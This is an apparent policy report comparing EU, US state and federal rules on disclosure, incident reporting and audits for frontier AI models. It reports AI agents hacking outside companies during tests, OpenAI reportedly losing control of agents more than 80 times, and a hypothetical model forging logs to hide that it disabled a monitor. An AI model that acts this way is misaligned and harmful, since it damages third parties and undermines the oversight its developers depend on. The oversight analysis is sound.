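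Developers must give downstream providers the items marked for them without waiting for a request, but the authorities have to ask for theirs. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, an authority's request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, mainly when checking a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, that one company has built on another's model. Developers must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, which would help anyone investigating a fault years later.

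Waiting for the authorities to ask is reasonable for facts that exist for every model, such as its parameter count, because the AI Office knows they exist and can request them when they matter. But a regulator can't ask about a dangerous test result it doesn't know exists, so the Code requires developers of the most capable models to report without being asked.

### The model report

A signatory must give the AI Office a safety and security report, called a model report, by the time it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists what goes into it. It includes:

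- how the developer built the model, how people have used it, and how the developer wants it to behave, including the system prompt;
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail;
- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test;
- the risks with and without safeguards, and the limits of those safeguards;
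- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers;
- how the developer plans to develop the model further over the next six months.

The examples and the conditions fill two of the gaps Reed and colleagues found in public model cards. Random examples are especially valuable because a company that chose its own could pick reassuring ones. The AI Office can also ask for more.

The developer can't redact the report unless national security law requires it. The developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The AI Office could therefore have the developer's reasons for about three weeks before it sees all the test results behind them.

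Developers must update the report when something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the update before releasing the change. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due in less than a month.

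The deadline for the first report depends on market release, so a company could use a model to write training code for months before selling access to it, and the AI Office would receive the report describing that use only at the end. Meanwhile, the company must still run lighter tests and report serious incidents, but neither would give the AI Office as much information as the separate report on internal use that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

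The company publishes a summary of its model report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary describes the risk assessment and safeguards in general terms, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It need not publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, which broadly means that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests and poses no materially different risks.

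The Code lets the company decide first whether publication is "necessary" to assess the risk, and it does not settle how broadly to read that word. One could argue that publication is nearly always necessary, because an outside biologist might spot a flaw in a weapons test that both the company and the AI Office had missed. A company could reply that assessing the risk is the AI Office's job and that the office already has the full report.

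### Time and access for evaluators

The Code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own staff. It makes exceptions for a model that is similarly safe or safer, and for a company that searched early but could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the company must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

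Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, whether the team is internal or external. This period has to cover designing, debugging and running the tests and analyzing the results. It is a benchmark, so a developer could defend a shorter period for a simple test. Teams should also get enough computing power and engineering help to notice when a software bug has lowered a model's score.

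"Adequate access" can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can also include relevant training data and earlier test results. The words "as appropriate" qualify most of this list, and under the Code, developers should also weigh the security risks of deeper access. Two companies could therefore give evaluators very different access and both claim to comply.

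After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, again with an exception for similarly safe ones. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This may be more useful to the public than the summary, because evaluators who find a dangerous flaw can eventually publish it, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of part of its risk report.

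### Four deadlines for serious incidents

Signatories must report a serious incident to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
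| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if that involvement is only reasonably likely. Companies get more time to report a death than a data breach, probably because other people can still limit the damage from a breach or a failing power grid if they hear about it quickly. Establishing that a chatbot contributed to someone's death may take longer, and a faster report can't reverse the death. New York and Illinois will soon use a single 72-hour deadline for most critical safety incidents instead.

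The initial report covers what happened, when, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. If the company doesn't yet know one of these things, it must record that the information is missing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the company must report what it knows and can leave the root cause analysis for later. The company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

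The dates below show how this would work if someone stole a model's weights (its parameters). The thief could then run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Date in 2027 | Event | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | An intruder copies the weights, and nobody notices | Nothing yet |
| March 10 | Staff find evidence that a theft is reasonably likely | Start preparing a report |
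| March 15 | Staff still don't know who did it | Send the initial report, recording the gaps |
| April 12 | The investigation continues | Send an intermediate report |
| May 10 | The investigation continues | Send another intermediate report |
| June 1 | The company has fixed the vulnerability, assessed the risks from the stolen copy and taken steps to limit them | Treat the incident as resolved |
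| July 31 | | Send the final report, with the root cause |

If the thief used the model to cause irreversible damage to a power grid on April 20 and the developer learned of it that day, a report on the damage would be due by April 22. The theft is also a reason to update the model report, because the developer may have originally justified releasing the model on the assumption that nobody else could run it without safeguards.

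The example shows two weaknesses in the rules. First, the company's failure to notice the theft delays its deadline by nine days, and worse monitoring would delay it further. NHTSA's crash-reporting order has the same problem. Second, the Code counts an incident as resolved once the company has repaired the harm "if possible" and has assessed and mitigated the related risks. Nobody can take back a copied file, so the incident could count as resolved while the thief still had the model. The final report should therefore list the remaining risks, and the company should have to reopen the case if the stolen copy turns up.

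Anthropic's July 2026 incidents provide a rough test of the five-day deadline. The company had found three break-ins by July 24. If they counted as serious breaches, a report would have been due by July 29, the day before Anthropic's public post, and an intermediate report by August 26. Regular updates seem especially useful in this case because Anthropic's account changed in both August and September.

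The Code's incident rules require a developer to identify the victims to the AI Office, but not to warn the victims. Other laws may require a warning, for example if the incident exposed personal data. A rule specific to AI incidents, with a deadline in hours, would be clearer.

It is also unclear how well the reporting system worked in July. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. If he was right, the company either did not think the five-day rule applied or did not follow it.

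### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require a developer to reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same as for a missing chatbot notice. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

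The AI Office started with the mildest of these powers, requesting information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The Commission confirmed on September 1 that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of questions, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed particularly at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office or had not published the required summary of their training data.

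Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* asked whether the office would use information requests routinely or save them for exceptional cases. The office has since sent requests to more than 30 companies within a month, which suggests that it will use them routinely. This makes the half of the documentation form that companies provide on request more useful than it first appeared.

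The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would say only that it was assessing their replies.

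The main legal difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The break-ins happened during tests, so the companies can argue that the Act did not apply. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code partly supports this reading, because signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. Because the exclusion applies only before release, it would be much harder to invoke for a model that was already on the market when the company tested it.

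If the exemption does cover such tests, the rules have a serious gap, because a model that can break into a company does the same damage whether or not anyone can buy access to it. Legislators could close the gap by requiring incident reports whenever a model affects someone outside the developer, while exempting research that stays inside the developer.

Staffing also limits what the AI Office can do with the reports. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computation threshold within a few years. The office can exempt less advanced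 models, and will probably have to if its staff are to read the reports closely.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. These matter because developers can leave out of their reports whatever they have missed or prefer not to mention. A downstream provider may be the first to notice a problem with a model, when its own product suddenly malfunctions.

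Later amendments left the duties on general-purpose models in force but gave national authorities less reason, for now, to request the information in their column of the documentation form. The Code says they would request information about a model mainly to check high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, postponed the rules for those systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Many member states were also not ready. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which office would act as their single point of contact, which they were due to do by August 2025.

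### Developers that did not sign

Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to GPAI Safeguards, a website about the rules. Neither decision exempts a company from the Act. METR explains that if the developer of a model with systemic risk doesn't sign, it must demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses.

A company that doesn't sign the Code avoids its detailed requirements. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days come from the Code. A non-signatory could argue that eight days was prompt enough for a complicated theft. The AI Office could answer that the company's competitors manage five, and it would have a strong case, but it would have to argue the point each time. The company also can't be sure in advance that its own method will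 satisfy the office. This uncertainty gives companies a reason to sign, and the August questions about copyright and transparency gave them another.

### What the public gets

The Code gives the public less information than any other audience. A company publishes a summary of its model report only when it considers one necessary. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing items from the documentation form, although the Act separately requires a public summary of the training data. The Code does not provide for publishing incident reports, even in a reduced form like that of the crash reports NHTSA publishes every month.

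The usual reasons for secrecy apply to much of this material, especially the random outputs from weapons tests and the six-month development plan. Secrecy also helps the AI Office learn more, because companies would write their reports with competitors and journalists in mind if the office had to publish everything it received. The Act therefore requires officials to protect trade secrets and keep the information secure.

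These reasons are much weaker for the documentation that downstream providers receive. Anyone who builds a product on a model, including a competitor, can be a downstream provider. Confidentiality terms may slow the spread of the information, but a developer that sells access to thousands of businesses can hardly keep a list of intended uses secret. Publishing this column by default would do developers little harm and would give researchers and journalists the same basic facts about every model.

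A company should publish a summary of its model report unless it can persuade the AI Office that even a redacted summary would cause harm, which would reverse the default in the Code. The office could also publish the date and type of each serious incident, and what the model did to people outside the company, once disclosure no longer endangered the victims.

Europeans can often read more than the Code guarantees, because the largest developers publish system cards. But each company decides what to put in its card, and readers can't check the card against the confidential report. The AI Office can, and it could state publicly whether the card was a fair summary without revealing anything the company had removed.

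## US state reporting laws and unpublished federal reviews

Under the EU's rules, most of a developer's disclosures go to officials in confidence. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, instead requires mostly public documents, plus a few confidential reports to the state. It has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The federal government reviews some models before release but decided in August 2026 not to publish the rules for these reviews.

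### Who SB 53 covers

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves. If a company used 9 × 10^25 operations for the first stage and 2 × 10^25 to refine the model, the law would cover it because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The law covers a company once it starts such a training run.

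Many of the duties, and the fines of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded startup with few customers could train an equally dangerous model. It would have to report a serious incident, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. The legislature reasonably wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but a startup that can afford 10^26 operations is at or near the frontier. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

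### What each recipient gets

Much of the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
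- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

| Recipient | What it receives | When | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A framework for managing catastrophic risk | Reviewed every year, with material changes published within 30 days | Large developers |
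| The public | A transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | By the time the developer deploys the model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Large developers |
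| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | All frontier developers |
| Police or another suitable authority | Notice of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | All frontier developers |
| The Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company | Warnings about catastrophic risk or breaches of the law | At any time | Employees |

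SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover risks from using its models internally. The developer must follow the framework it has written, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

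Under SB 53, a smaller developer's transparency report needs only the company's website, a contact method, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A user would learn what the model is for but not what it gets wrong. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all of this in a system card, so SB 53 mostly requires what the largest developers already published.

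The reporting requirement addresses one cause of late model cards. The report is due by the time any third party can use the model, unless that party is mainly developing or evaluating it. For a model above the computation threshold, a label such as "experimental", which Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, would no longer postpone the deadline.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, receives the only regular reports about models that nobody outside the developer can use. These reports resemble the separate report on internal deployment that Charnock and colleagues proposed, but contain much less detail. The office receives a summary, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand the full assessment, so officials cannot use the law to check the evidence behind a claim that an internal model poses little risk.

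Incident reports are also brief. They contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can file reports too, although the office has to review only those from developers. A developer that later learns more "may" file an amended report, so a company that revised its account of an incident, as Anthropic did, could leave its first explanation on file. The EU's Code and the US crash-reporting order both require updates.

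### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Kind of incident | A case that would qualify | A case that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, resulting in death or injury | A thief uses a stolen model to shut down a hospital, and patients die | A thief steals the weights, and nobody has yet been hurt |
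| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | A model helps someone release a pathogen that kills 60 people | A model's unsupervised cyberattack causes $400 million in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | An escaped agent disables medical equipment and injures a patient | An escaped agent deletes a company's records |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A model used for internal research forges logs to hide that it disabled a monitor | A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it |

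The first three kinds require actual harm, and the threshold for the second is so high that there might never be a report. Only the fourth would give the state a warning before anyone is hurt. It is well chosen, because a model that deceives its developer has weakened the main safeguard against all the other harms. But the developer has to notice the deception and decide that the risk has "materially" increased before reporting it.

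Anthropic's July break-ins would be hard to fit under any of the four. Nobody was injured, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and the models targeted outside companies, not Anthropic's own monitoring. The law also didn't cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, an omission that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

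A better definition would include any unauthorized access by a model to a system outside the company, even if it does little or no damage. Companies would then have to file more reports, many of them about trivial events. NHTSA handles a similar problem by giving companies longer to report minor crashes, and California could do the same.

### Redactions and what the state may publish

A developer can redact its framework and transparency reports to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

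Describing redactions is useful because readers then know that something is missing. But SB 53 doesn't require an independent review of the unredacted original, like the one METR did of Anthropic's risk report. Keeping the original for five years helps mainly if the Attorney General or a court later demands it.

Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use and reports from employees are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials can pass incident reports and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks of doing so.

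From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature and governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. Few companies train models above the threshold, so even a short description of an incident could identify the company, and the office may report little more than totals. By contrast, NHTSA names the manufacturer in its monthly crash data. Public safety is a good reason to delay publishing the details of an incident until the company has fixed the cause, but a much weaker reason for never naming the company.

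### Employees who report problems

A developer's staff may be the first to know that the company has left something out of a report. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate the problem.

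Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except with anyone the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that reporting a problem contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This helps employees because the company holds most of the evidence about why it punished someone.

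The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. "Illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 leaves in place an older California law that protects any employee who reports a legal violation. But the two laws may not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports something dangerous but legal. For example, a company could lawfully write a framework with an unreasonably high danger threshold, and that engineer would have little protection for warning the state about it.

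The list of protected recipients also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. One of them had been OpenAI's contact for two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, during reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

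Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. Still, SB 53 would not protect an employee who told an evaluator that the company was withholding relevant evidence, even if the company had hired that evaluator to look for it. Lawmakers could extend this protection to disclosures made to evaluators about information within the scope of their review, and require evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential.

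### Allegations and lawsuits in California

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The model had reached that risk level, but the Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

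OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called its own wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had said in the model's safety report that it needed the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work autonomously for long periods. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law.

Whichever reading is correct, the case shows that SB 53 creates a perverse incentive to write vague promises. The law makes a company's promises enforceable, and vague promises are harder to break. The ban on materially false or misleading statements doesn't help much, because it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. A regulator with the power to require a clearer framework could fix this, but SB 53 gives no agency that power.

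California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the hacks its models carried out that summer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so SB 53 could still matter in the case.

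Part of California's lawsuit against OpenAI is about disclosure. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served subpoenas. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had recently admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These claims, reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), have not been tested in court.

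SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report these 80 cases individually unless someone was injured or a model deceived the company in a sufficiently dangerous way. The state learned the total through an investigation that it opened only after a very public attack.

### What New York and Illinois changed

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have already copied the law's basic design, including the 10^26 threshold, in the RAISE Act and SB 315.

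| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
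| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The shorter deadline could make a difference, because a state agency loses much of the benefit of requiring a report if it reads about the incident in the news first. Anthropic had found its first three break-ins by July 24. If they had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 27, three days before the company published its own account. California's deadline would have expired on August 8, nine days after the company's account.

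Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's new office can also write rules. This power may matter more than the deadline, because the office could fill gaps in the law's requirements without waiting for the legislature. The law applies to developers that make their models available in New York. Companies that only build products on someone else's model are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers.

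Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the emergency management agency by January 1, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the act strengthens companies' duties to run internal channels for whistleblowers and prevents cities and counties from making their own AI rules. Like California, Illinois will publish only aggregated information about incidents and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

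### The Illinois audit

SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The developer therefore chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits, which creates the same risk that an auditor who wants to be hired again will go easy on the client.

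The auditor checks whether the company does what its documents describe. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from requiring companies to document their risk management processes to requiring them to show that those processes work as intended.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that biologists will test each new model before release and that a committee will review their results. An auditor can check when the biologists ran the tests, which version of the model they tested, and whether the committee met before the release date. The company could pass this audit and still release a dangerous model if the test was too easy or the framework set the danger threshold too high. An auditor who checked only procedure would confirm that OpenAI had run its virology test for o3, but might never ask why the company had used an easier format.

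A safety auditor would have to repeat the tests, design harder ones and decide how much risk is acceptable. There is no agreed standard for acceptable risk, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies' own policies define it badly. A state can't easily hold a private auditor to a standard that nobody has written, so it makes sense that Illinois started with compliance.

A compliance audit can also uncover serious problems, even if the auditor makes no judgment about AI safety. When Anthropic searched its test runs for incidents, it missed the fourth break-in because its list of runs was incomplete. An auditor could have found the gap by comparing that list with a complete list of the runs on Anthropic's servers. This check only works if the auditor can get the complete list from a source other than the team that did the search.

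The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). State officials need every failure the auditor found, with the evidence, so they can decide whether to investigate. The public does not need the details of a security weakness, but does need to know which promises the auditor checked, which it could not check and which the company broke. A bare statement that the company "complied" would be as uninformative as it is under IEEE 7001.

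### A federal review with unpublished rules

The state laws make companies publish their own rules, but the federal government hasn't published the rules for companies in its review. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) describes the executive order behind the review, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to prepare a classified set of tests and a voluntary framework. The tests would determine which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their hacking ability. The framework would give the government and selected "trusted partners" access to these models for up to 30 days before their public release. The order rules out using the framework as a mandatory licensing or approval system.

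The White House announced on August 3 that its framework for testing AI models was complete. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would use them. The next day, officials discussed the framework with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The officials confirmed that only companies at the meeting would learn the details. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

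There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing tests of advanced hacking could reveal unpatched software vulnerabilities. Published questions can end up in training data, letting a later model score well from memory. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it.

These arguments for secrecy apply to the tests, but not to which companies are expected to take part, who may examine a model, how long the examiners have, or what happens if they find something dangerous. The White House's choice of readers also weakens the arguments, because the few who have read the framework include the companies with the strongest reason to exploit a gap in it.

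Smaller developers complain that they can't prepare a release for a review whose rules only their larger competitors know. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. According to 高, five Democratic senators also asked the White House for its criteria for evaluating models and called for transparent rules set by legislation instead of changing, ad hoc instructions.

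The review may also not be fully voluntary. In June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to partners that officials approved individually. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the arrangement "soft compliance", because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. If she is right, the lack of published rules matters more, because a company can't invoke a standard it hasn't seen.

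The framework also exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Supporters argue that these models increase competition and help defenders improve security. But if someone finds a dangerous ability in an open model after its release, the developer can't withdraw it as it could a closed model. A review before release would therefore be more valuable for a highly capable open model than for an equally capable closed one.

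The White House could keep the tests classified but publish the procedure. For each model, it could also publish the dates of the review and whether officials had asked for changes, without revealing what they found. People would then at least know whether a model had been reviewed.

### Federal promises about audits

The White House has been more open about a separate agreement. On September 30, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a four-point pledge that emphasized internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* called this a self-regulatory framework. The pledge had no deadlines, but the White House published some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to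 monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These auditors could start work at least a year before Illinois requires an audit. But the promises are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December and publishing nothing. A company that ignores the Illinois audit requirement, by contrast, can be fined.

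### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would replace some of this improvisation with a national law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would set standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations.

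LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI wants a federal standard to replace the existing state laws, while Anthropic opposes that unless the federal law is at least as strong. A single law would spare companies from filing the same incident report in three states under two deadlines. That benefit would not justify replacing the Illinois audit with something weaker or adopting California's definition of an incident nationwide.

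California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois has a similar process that also covers risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This lets a company file one report without allowing a weak federal rule to displace a stronger state one. However, Congress can override California's arrangement, because the state's SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it.

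### The FTC's compulsory demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating AI developers without waiting for new legislation. The agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation it began in summer 2026, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

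These demands can reveal much more than a report under SB 53, because a company decides whether an incident qualifies under that law and writes the report itself. The FTC chooses its own questions, including about incidents below California's threshold, and can ask an executive to explain an answer under oath. But an investigation takes months and usually begins after something has gone wrong, so it can't replace regular reporting. The public may also learn little unless the agency brings a case.

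The FTC also needs a legal basis, and its authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices. An organization that an AI model hacked during a test may never have been the developer's customer, so the FTC would have an easier case if the developer had told its customers that it ran such tests securely when it did not. California makes this kind of argument in its lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring.

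A cautious lawyer might advise a company to give fewer assurances if false ones can lead to a lawsuit. SB 53 limits that option for large developers by requiring them to publish a framework and summarize their risk assessments for each new model. The FTC and state attorneys general can then compare specific claims in these documents with what the company did.

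## How much auditors are allowed to see

Checking a developer's claims against what it did requires access to its models, records and staff. The FTC can demand much of this, but an auditor usually sees only what the developer agrees to show. Two auditors might both report finding no problems, although one spent three weeks prompting a model and the other spent months reading internal records.

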